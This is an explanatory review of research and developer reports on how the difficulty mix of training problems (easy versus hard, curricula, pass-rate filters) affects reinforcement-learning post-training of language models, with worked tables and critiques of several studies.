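If one attempt in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125, so training makes the correct attempt much more probable and the others slightly less so. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

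1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Pass rate | Chance of a useful group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

A problem the model solves 99% of the time is as unlikely to give a useful group as one it solves 1% of the time. But as the model improves, the easy problem becomes even less useful and the hard one becomes more useful. Increasing the group size from 8 attempts to 64 also raises the chance of a useful group at a 1% pass rate from 8% to 47%, but it takes eight times the compute.

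The formula favours problems of intermediate difficulty, and many developers' sampling rules follow from it. It may also be one reason why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. But it describes only how often a problem gives the model something to learn, not whether practice on easier problems helps with harder ones. Experiments on that question have had conflicting results.

### When no attempt ever succeeds

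Prakash and Buvanesh studied the extreme case, where the model never solves the hard task. In their puzzle, ten branches of ten nodes each extend from a central node. The model reads a list of the connections and has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they used never succeeded, so it presumably couldn't follow such a long branch reliably.

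They tried four RL algorithms. The first, Dr. GRPO, is a simple version of GRPO. The second, VinePPO, scores each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the solution several times from before and after the step. The third makes the same kind of estimate using completions from another model. The fourth rewards the model if at least one of several attempts succeeds, which encourages it to vary its attempts.

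All four stayed at zero. Scoring individual steps didn't help, because when every completion fails, the estimated chance of success is zero before and after each step. The algorithms worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. The researchers also gave the third algorithm helper models that could solve the hard graphs. Many steps then received nonzero scores, but the model often ended up repeating the same characters or words.

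Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to solve the ten-by-ten graphs by changing the training data. They kept Dr. GRPO unchanged and mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. A model trained on this mixture reached about 85% on the hard task, compared with about 65% for one trained only on the five-by-five graphs.

Most of the improvement therefore came from easy-to-hard generalisation. The easy graphs also made the hard ones usable for training. This experiment used five attempts per problem, so at a 65% pass rate, about 88% of groups contain both successes and failures.

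Two other easy sets failed. On graphs with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which rarely works when there are ten branches. Graphs with five branches of two nodes needed only a lookup in the list of connections, so the model never learned to go back and try another branch. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture.

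When the researchers mixed all three easy sets and the hard graphs in equal shares, the model learned to solve all of them. The two unhelpful sets did no lasting harm, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which easy graphs would help. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that easy problems teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and returning to the centre. The model can then combine these skills to search for a solution, which is far easier than finding the right sequence of tokens by chance. They note that these results may not extend to mathematics or programming.

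Two other papers support parts of this account. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that RL finds an efficient step-by-step procedure if the training data contain enough simple examples, and that learning is intractable without them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied multiplication problems of different lengths. When the lengths varied smoothly, the model learned the shorter problems first and progressed steadily to longer ones, even though the data were in random order. When there were large gaps between the lengths, progress on the longest problems stalled for a long time, and sometimes permanently.

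### When easy problems get in the way

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with maths problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on 256 hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, or on those problems plus 256 easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time.

Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones. But progress soon levelled off, and the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than the one trained on hard problems alone. Adding problems with a pass rate of about 60% worked even less well.

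The table shows some of the final results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The last two columns give pass@1 on two school competitions, AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). HMMT is generally harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
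| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

The hard problems were used in training, while the competition problems were new. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, but raised it on AIME by 12 points. Qu and colleagues explain that the easy problems are similar in difficulty to the competition problems. The mixture is therefore the better choice for a developer whose target is AIME.

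Qu and colleagues attribute the poor results on the hard set to *ray interference*, a tendency of RL to keep improving the model where it already earns rewards, at the expense of progress elsewhere. This happens partly because the model gets stronger feedback on easier problems. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number controls the pass rate p through a logistic curve, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p). It is about 37 times larger at a pass rate of 30% than at 0.57%, the base model's pass rate on the hard set. Since the model uses the same weights for all problems, these larger updates can also strengthen habits that don't work on the hard problems, such as exploring only two branches in the graph puzzle.

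To study this in isolation, they trained the model on just one hard problem and one easy problem. They chose the easy problem whose text was either most or least similar to the hard one, according to the model's internal representations. Both easy problems had about the same initial pass rate. When trained on only the hard problem, the model earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then improved quickly. Adding the least similar easy problem made learning the hard one much slower.

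The effect of the related problem is less clear. Qu and colleagues write in the main text that it slightly accelerated training, but they write in a figure caption that the hard problem took many more steps to learn than when trained on alone. Problems with similar wording may also need different methods.

Interference may not explain the whole decline on the larger hard set. If every run has the same total number of attempts, hard problems get half of them in the even mixture but only about a fifth when there are 1,000 easy problems. The model would then have practiced much less on the problems in the first two columns.

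### Easier versions of the same problem

Qu and colleagues helped the model with hard problems by giving it the beginning of a human solution and asking it to continue. For each problem, they tried beginnings of several lengths and chose the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random one covering less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts included the beginning of a solution, and the other half contained only the original problem.

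This raised pass@1 on the original hard problems to 15.5% and pass@16 to 42.5%. With 1,000 easy problems added, pass@1 was still 14.0%, compared with 2.2% for the same mixture without help. Accuracy on AIME was almost unchanged at 62.0%, and on HMMT it rose from 37.0% to 40.5%.

A problem with part of its solution supplied is an easier problem, so this method also mixes easy and hard examples, but here every easy example shares its solution with a hard one. Qu and colleagues tested whether this overlap matters by telling the model not to repeat or refer to any of the steps it was given. The model then solved more problems with the supplied steps but fewer without them. Their explanation is that when the model goes back over the supplied steps, it learns how to reach them from the original problem.

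Supervised fine-tuning on the complete human solutions worked far worse. Pass@1 on the hard set was only 2.0%, and accuracy on AIME fell to 33.9%. The solutions were written in a style very different from the model's own reasoning.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) makes hard problems easier by changing the form of the answer, for example from open-ended to multiple choice. It started with problems that a model failed in all 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO achieved little or nothing on these problems. The model did better on the reformulated versions and, after fine-tuning on its own correct answers, also improved on the original questions.

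Related problems don't always bring such clear benefits. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues had a teacher model write two easier versions of each of 1,012 hard programming problems. In one set, the hard problem asks for the smallest angle that covers all directions leaving each point on a map, and the easiest version asks for the angle between two compass directions. For comparison, they assembled unrelated problems with the same distribution of pass rates.

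Under two easy-to-hard schedules, Qwen3-8B learned to solve more of the medium and hard training problems when the easier ones were related to them than when they were unrelated. But on separate programming and maths tests, the differences were small and inconsistent. The unrelated problems covered more topics, which may have offset some of the benefit of related ones.

### Hard examples on a limited budget

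In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems to use when a developer can afford only a tenth of the available set. They measured pass rates with five or ten attempts per problem, then trained models on the easiest, middle, hardest or a random tenth. The number of attempts and updates was the same each time. The two tasks were GSM8K, the school maths word problems, and a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points:

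| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

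Training on the hardest problems gave the best result every time. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34.1% of training steps on the hardest problems had both correct and incorrect attempts, compared with 3.7% on the easiest. Across tasks and models, this share explained about two thirds of the variation in improvement. It also fits the results for Llama, which started out weaker. Even on Llama's easiest problems, 20.9% of steps had both correct and incorrect attempts, and training on these problems worked nearly as well as training on the hardest.

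The random tenth is a natural mixture of difficulties, and training on it came within 1 to 5 points of training on the hardest tenth on GSM8K. The results for the object puzzle are less certain because a tenth of its training set is only 12 problems. The gains on GSM8K are surprisingly large. A gain of 39.4 points means that Qwen3-14B, a fairly strong model, started at 60.6% or lower on school maths. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the required format.

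In a more direct test of adding easier problems, Pikus and colleagues compared training on only the problems with a pass rate below 25% to training on the complete set. Using the complete set lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 84% to 77% for Qwen3-4B and from 86% to 85% for Qwen3-8B. On the object puzzle, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Qwen3-4B but raised it by 3 points for Qwen3-8B.

They also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 AIME questions, counting a question as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Training on the hardest problems raised the score from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question. This is very weak evidence that hard training problems improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

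*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* found the reverse pattern for a weaker model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, while one trained on all five levels solved 24.9%. The easy-only model also did better on level 5, the hardest. Training on a random sample the same size as the easy set gave worse results than training on the full set, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

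These findings are compatible if "hard" means different things in the two studies. The hardest tenth of GSM8K still gave the stronger models useful groups in about a third of steps. Competition problems probably gave the small model far fewer. Sancaktar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 programming problems of one difficulty level, the model improved quickly at first on easy problems and learned slowly on hard ones because rewards were rare. Medium problems gave the best balance.

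The effect of mixing difficulties depends on the type of task as well as on pass rates. In *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained with RL on a small number of easy counting problems failed on harder ones, while models trained on mixed difficulties did consistently well. On graph problems, easy-only training was slightly better overall, but neither training set produced good results on medium or hard problems, partly because the models ran out of space for their answers. On spatial problems, the two training sets worked about equally well.

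### Fixed mixtures and schedules

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, added easier levels one at a time to a fixed mixture. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three tasks: Blocksworld, which requires planning how to restack blocks; Countdown, which requires reaching a target number by arithmetic on given numbers; and MATH. These are the accuracies on the hard level of each task:

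| Levels in training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Medium and hard | 0.0% | 19.2% | 42.5% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 0.0% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| Trivial, easy, medium and hard | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |

On Blocksworld, the model could initially solve only some of the trivial problems, and it made no progress on hard ones until training included the trivial ones. On Countdown, training on hard problems alone worked with a pass rate of just 0.1%, and adding all the easier levels did not change accuracy on hard problems. On MATH, easier levels helped even though the model could already solve some hard problems.

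Parashar and colleagues then compared the four-level mixture with schedules that move from easy to hard. A strict curriculum trains on one level at a time. Their own method keeps all levels available but changes their shares gradually. Numbering the levels from 0 (trivial) to 3 (hard), the share of level k after a fraction s of training is proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), where x = 3 × s^β

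A small β moves training quickly towards hard problems, and a small σ concentrates it on fewer difficulty levels at a time. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, trivial problems fall to about 4% of the data after a tenth of training. Halfway through, 45% of the data is medium and 47% is hard.

| Schedule | Blocksworld, hard | Countdown, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares throughout | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
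| Strict curriculum | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gradual, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

The best schedule for Countdown was a poor choice for Blocksworld, and vice versa. The paper's main results use the best of three gradual settings for each task, so they overstate what a developer could expect from a setting chosen in advance. Only the fastest of these schedules beat equal shares on all three tasks, and its advantage on Countdown was just 0.8 points. The paper reports 26.3% for equal shares on Blocksworld in one table and 21.1% in three others, so differences of a few points may be noise.

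Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer training samples than learning the hard task directly. But they assume that direct learning needs some factor more samples than the last stage of the curriculum. In their numerical example, the two easier stages together need 77% as many samples as the last one. The curriculum needs fewer samples overall because they assume that direct learning needs 80% more than that last stage.

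Other studies do not consistently support training from easy to hard. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), this order gave better results on hard logic problems and the reverse order gave better results on easy ones, but a uniform mixture did better overall than either. Sancaktar and colleagues found that a uniform mixture mostly improved performance on easy programming problems, and that an easy-to-hard schedule had a similar weakness. Moving from medium problems to easier ones gave better results on medium problems but helped little on hard ones.

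They had expected this because a model's attempts become less varied as RL makes successful answers more probable. Starting with easy problems could therefore reduce the variety that the model will need for hard ones. But they note that it is unclear whether their reverse schedule is any better than training only on medium problems.

### Mixtures for programming and agents

*BenchEvolver* (2026) tested whether harder problems add something to an existing training set. The method takes programming problems that a model already solves reliably and has the model rewrite them into harder ones. A new problem is kept only if the model's success rate falls but stays above zero. Starting from 880 problems, the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b produced 586 harder ones. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on each set and on both together:

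| Training set | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 original problems | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 harder problems | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The last column is a separate test of problems that another model rewrote to be harder. Adding the harder problems to the originals improved accuracy on every test, by 2.1 to 3.7 points. Adding the originals to the harder problems changed accuracy by only −0.9 to +1.1 points. On the first two tests, 1.1 points is about one problem. The scores are also the highest reached at any point in training, averaged over two runs, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

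In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as agents, which use software tools to complete tasks such as repairing code, working in a command-line terminal and managing office documents. For most types of task, the method gives 20% of the sampling budget to tasks the model has never solved, 60% to tasks it has solved at least once, and 20% to tasks from earlier stages of training. Within the 60%, it favours tasks with a recent success rate near 25%. A task at 25% is about 90 times as likely to be chosen as one at 100%.

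The average score of Qwen3.5-27B on five benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.2 after the first stage of training and to 60.1 after the second. These gains show that the whole method works, but they don't isolate the effect of the difficulty mixture, because the second stage also added thousands of tasks and a new type of task.

A separate experiment on developing software features isolated the effect of the sampling rule. The researchers had first screened the tasks with a different, faster model, which failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. Uniform sampling therefore devoted much of its training to tasks that were likely to give no reward. After 25 training steps, the new rule scored 42.9% and uniform sampling 39.8%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points, so the rule's advantage is uncertain. Uniform sampling led to first successes on 33 previously unsolved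 tasks, compared with 15 for the new rule. Sampling partly solved tasks more often may have made the model more reliable while reducing the number of new solutions it found.

### Why the studies disagree

One difference between the two studies is whether the model ever earned a reward on the hard problems. Prakash and Buvanesh's model never solved the hard graphs, so without easier ones it had nothing to learn from. Qu and colleagues' model failed all 128 attempts used to select the hard problems, but it succeeded in 0.6% of later attempts, and training on these problems alone raised that to 13.6%. Learning could start without easy problems, so their drawbacks were easier to see.

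Parashar and colleagues come closest to testing this explanation, because they used the same model and algorithm throughout. The model needed easier levels on Blocksworld, where training on hard problems alone achieved nothing, but not on Countdown, where training on hard problems alone worked. But the two tasks also differ in other ways. On MATH, easier levels helped even though the model was already earning rewards on hard problems, so easy examples must be able to help in some way besides providing the first rewards.

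There is stronger evidence that easy problems need to teach a strategy that works on the hard ones. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, changing only the shape of the easy graphs determined whether the model learned the hard task. Qu and colleagues' experiment with partial solutions also supports this. The evidence is weaker for ordinary problems. Qu and colleagues compared related and unrelated problems using only one hard problem, and the larger comparison by Sancaktar and colleagues found little effect on separate tests.

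The gap between difficulty levels may also matter. Qu and colleagues combined problems that the model solved 30% or 60% of the time with problems it almost never solved. The multiplication experiments suggest that such a gap could stall progress. This is plausible but untested for their maths problems, because they didn't try a mixture with intermediate levels.

It is also unclear how much harm comes from interference and how much from giving hard problems fewer attempts. An experiment to separate the two would have to keep the number of attempts at hard problems fixed while adding easy problems. If the decline disappeared, a developer could avoid it by running more attempts. If it remained, the easy problems themselves would be the cause.

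Finally, the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two training sets. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that training on hard problems increases pass@k, which reflects how many different problems a model can solve, while training on easy problems reduces it. Long training on hard problems lowered pass@1 because the model forgot how to solve easy ones. In Qu and colleagues' results on HMMT, the two metrics also moved in opposite directions. Adding 1,000 easy problems to the hard ones raised pass@1 from 31.0% to 37.0% but lowered pass@16 from 63.8% to 60.1%. The mixture is therefore better for a developer who needs a correct answer on the first attempt, while hard problems alone are better for one who can check 16 attempts and keep the best.

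## What model developers report doing with easy data

Companies that train large models have to choose a mixture of difficulties even though researchers don't yet agree on one. Their technical reports describe how they select data for *post-training*, the stages after pretraining, usually SFT followed by RL. Most of the recipes below remove problems that the model already solves reliably, with widely differing cut-offs, but a few deliberately keep some of those problems.

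Developers make these choices to get a competitive model out of limited computing time. They rarely train a second full-size model to test one choice, and they often change the data, the algorithm and the starting model together, so it is hard to attribute a good final score to any single choice. Some reports include a comparison, but usually on a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training).

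### Removing easy examples before supervised fine-tuning

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports one of the largest cuts of easy data. Meta used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT data, removed more than half of the data as easy, and did light SFT on the rest. Meta had found that SFT can constrain a model too much, which reduces exploration during RL and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths.

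For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, Meta removed 95% of the SFT data. Meta said it did this to focus on quality and efficiency, and it did not describe all of the removed data as easy. It published no comparison for either cut.

For *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai removed the half of its prompts with the shortest responses, treating response length as a sign of difficulty. It reported that results in maths and science improved by 2% to 4%, even though the model trained on half as much data. Generating four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1% to 2%. Liu and colleagues also found an improvement when they removed the shortest tenth of the solutions from large training sets. But Z.ai's figures cover only maths and science, so the discarded prompts may still have been useful for other things, such as everyday conversation.

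*S1-VL* (2026), which describes a model that answers scientific questions about images, uses the same difficulty filter for SFT and RL. The RL set contains 20,000 problems that the model solved in fewer than four of ten attempts, and the SFT set contains 60,000 correct solutions to those problems. This avoids the imbalance in Chaudhry's experiment, where most of the correct solutions came from easier problems.

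### Dropping problems the model always or never solves

Many developers discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails during RL training, because these groups are useless for RL. Xiaomi does this in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Each training step uses 1,568 problems with 16 attempts each, and an attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so an all-correct group uses about two million tokens before it is discarded. RL for the larger of the two models cost $2.6 million, and generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of its computing cost.

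Discarding a group at this point keeps it out of the update but doesn't recover the cost of generating it. If 60% of groups are all correct or all wrong, the developer has to generate 2.5 groups for every usable one. It is cheaper to screen out such problems before training, usually by having the SFT checkpoint attempt each one several times. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *AgentOmnia* (2026) and *P1-VL* (2026) all describe such a screen, as does *S1-VL*:

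| Model | Tasks | Dropped as too easy |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Maths | Solved in more than 90% of 16 attempts |
| MiMo-7B | Programming | Solved in all 16 attempts |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Maths, programming, tool use and others | Solved in every attempt |
| AgentOmnia | Agent tasks | Pass rate above 80% |
| P1-VL | Olympiad physics with images | Pass rate above 70% |
| S1-VL | Scientific questions with images | Solved in at least 40% of 10 attempts |

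Xiaomi writes that its maths rule removed "approximately 50% of easy problems", which could mean half of the whole set or half of the easy problems in it. After all the filtering, 100,000 maths problems and 30,000 programming problems remained.

A rule's strictness also depends on the number of attempts. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) keeps a problem if the model attempts it at least four times, with at least two successes and two failures. If the model solves a problem half the time, this rule has a 62.5% chance of discarding it after four attempts, but a 7% chance after eight.

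Problems that the model never solves are harder to judge, because the reference answer may be wrong. For MiMo-7B, Xiaomi removed maths problems that stronger reasoning models also could not solve. P1-VL tries to separate difficult problems from malformed ones and recover the usable ones. AgentOmnia's training set has equal shares of tasks at each success rate from 0% to 80%, so it includes some that the SFT checkpoint never completed.

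Xiaomi also changed the reward so that MiMo-7B could learn from hard programming problems. A program normally earns a reward only if it passes every test. Xiaomi grouped each problem's tests by difficulty and gave partial credit for passing the easier groups, as programming olympiads do. The model can then earn some reward on a hard problem even if the mixture contains no easy problems.

Developers can adjust the difficulty of program-generated tasks instead of discarding them. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report (2026)* describes an RL stage in which every type of task starts at the difficulty where the model succeeds half the time. The developers found this level by fitting a curve similar to the Rasch model to the results, and kept adjusting the difficulty during training.

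Published tests of the cut-offs themselves are less common. A research study, *QUBRIC* (2026), compared three ranges of pass rates for open-ended questions graded against a list of criteria:

| Pass rates kept | Examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
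| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The hardest range gave the weakest results overall, but it also had less than half as many examples. The other two ranges were nearly equal in size, and the easier one did worse on both ArenaHard tests but better on the legal one, so no single cut-off gave the best results for every target.

### Moving from easier to harder problems

Several developers change the mixture as the model improves. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this. An SFT model attempted each problem ten times, and the developers filtered out most of the trivial ones. Training then moved from easier to harder problems. The developers also sampled each problem in proportion to 1 minus its success rate, so a problem solved 10% of the time came up nine times as often as one solved 90% of the time. This rule gives the most weight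 to problems the model never solves, which provide no training signal.

Du and colleagues sampled uniformly from easy and hard problems until iteration 24, then used only hard problems. This gave better results than sampling uniformly from both throughout training.

*GLM-4.5* describes a similar switch. The first stage used moderately difficult problems. The second used problems that the model failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512, all from a pool with verified answers. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would have about a 92% chance of meeting this condition. On a smaller experimental model, AIME accuracy kept rising after the switch, while it levelled off in a run that continued with moderately difficult problems.

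NVIDIA's schedule for Nemotron 3 Nano is more gradual. The pass rates of the problems in each batch follow a bell curve, and its centre moves steadily from high pass rates to low ones. When progress levels off, NVIDIA measures the pass rates again with the best checkpoint and builds a new schedule. NVIDIA compared this method with random sampling, keeping each subject's share the same. Random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones effectively, much like the interference that Qu and colleagues describe.

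These three comparisons support reducing the share of easier problems as training goes on. They don't show that the easier problems helped at the start, because none included a run on hard problems alone. In NVIDIA's case, the schedule may have changed the overall share of hard problems as well as their order. Comparing the schedule with a fixed mixture that has the same overall shares would separate the two effects.

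The Kimi and P1-VL schedules both include hard problems from the start, whereas Zaremba and Sutskever's strict order held them back until late in training. In the Kimi comparison, only the easy problems were later removed. P1-VL's schedule starts with all problems below a pass rate of 70% and then lowers that limit in stages. Its developers worried that training only on difficult problems from the start would make the updates unstable.

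*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, describes a schedule without fixed stages. Before training, the developers graded difficulty by combining pass rates from several models with expert ratings. They kept grading it during RL because many examples became trivial as the models improved.

### Keeping a few easy problems for stability

The clearest case for keeping solved problems comes from MiMo-7B. As the model improved, it solved more and more problems on every attempt, and Xiaomi had to generate more attempts to fill each batch. Removing the solved problems would have fixed this, but in preliminary studies it made updates to the model much less stable. Xiaomi therefore moved them to a separate pool and drew from it with a probability of 10%.

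A 10% pool of easy problems can count as either adding or removing easy data, depending on the comparison. If the model solves 60% of the problems on every attempt late in training, uniform sampling uses 60% of the attempts on those problems. A 10% pool is then a large cut compared with uniform sampling, but an addition compared with removing those problems entirely.

Easy problems probably account for well below 10% of the actual updates. If the model now solves a problem from the pool 99% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a failure, and Xiaomi's filter discards the rest. In the remaining groups, the model has failed at a problem it used to solve every time. Learning from these failures could explain the added stability, but Xiaomi doesn't test this and gives no figures for the pool's effect.

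*AgentOmnia* reports that between 10% and 20% of its 5,000 RL tasks also appeared in the SFT data, which its developers say keeps the model from drifting too far during RL. These tasks are familiar to the model but not necessarily easy. NVIDIA instead trained Nemotron 3 Nano on all types of RL task at once, because training on a single type often caused lasting declines on other benchmarks.

Training only on problems the model already solves can also hurt performance. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a model to repair software on an initially fixed pool of 3,606 easy and hard tasks, and performance deteriorated as training continued after the model had learned them. This is very different from including a 10% share of solved problems, and the decline may be due more to repetition than to easiness.

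At the end of pretraining, NVIDIA extended the length of text that Nemotron 3 Nano can handle. It reports that training only on sequences of about 512,000 tokens slightly lowered scores on short inputs. After it mixed in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, scores improved on both short and long inputs. This would be a positive distribution shift if the long-input gain is relative to training on long sequences alone, but NVIDIA gives no figures for the comparison. Short texts also aren't always easy.

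### Comparing the recipes with the experiments

For SFT, the recipes broadly fit the experiments, in which harder examples worked better with larger datasets and stronger models. These developers have plenty of data, and some have very large models. But Meta cut easy data for a different reason, which is that it can leave a model less able to explore during later RL. Most of the SFT experiments couldn't test this because they measured accuracy straight after fine-tuning.

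Most of these developers use RL training mixtures that Qu and colleagues would describe as partly easy. The easy problems that caused interference in their experiments had pass rates of about 30% and 60%. Every rule in the table of cut-offs keeps problems with a 30% pass rate, and only S1-VL's drops those at 60%. Keeping these problems may suit the developers, because they compare their models on benchmarks such as AIME, where Qu and colleagues' mixture raised accuracy.

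The filters also come late in training. NVIDIA measured pass rates after SFT on more than 18 million examples, so a problem may have been easy by then because the model had already been trained on similar ones. Dropping it from RL doesn't show that such problems were unnecessary earlier.

The experiments offer less support for keeping easy problems to stabilize training. Replay and smaller updates can protect old abilities, but Xiaomi was concerned about unstable training on the task itself. Xiaomi reports no runs with a share of easy problems other than 10%, so a developer with a different model or a smaller problem set has little basis for copying that number.
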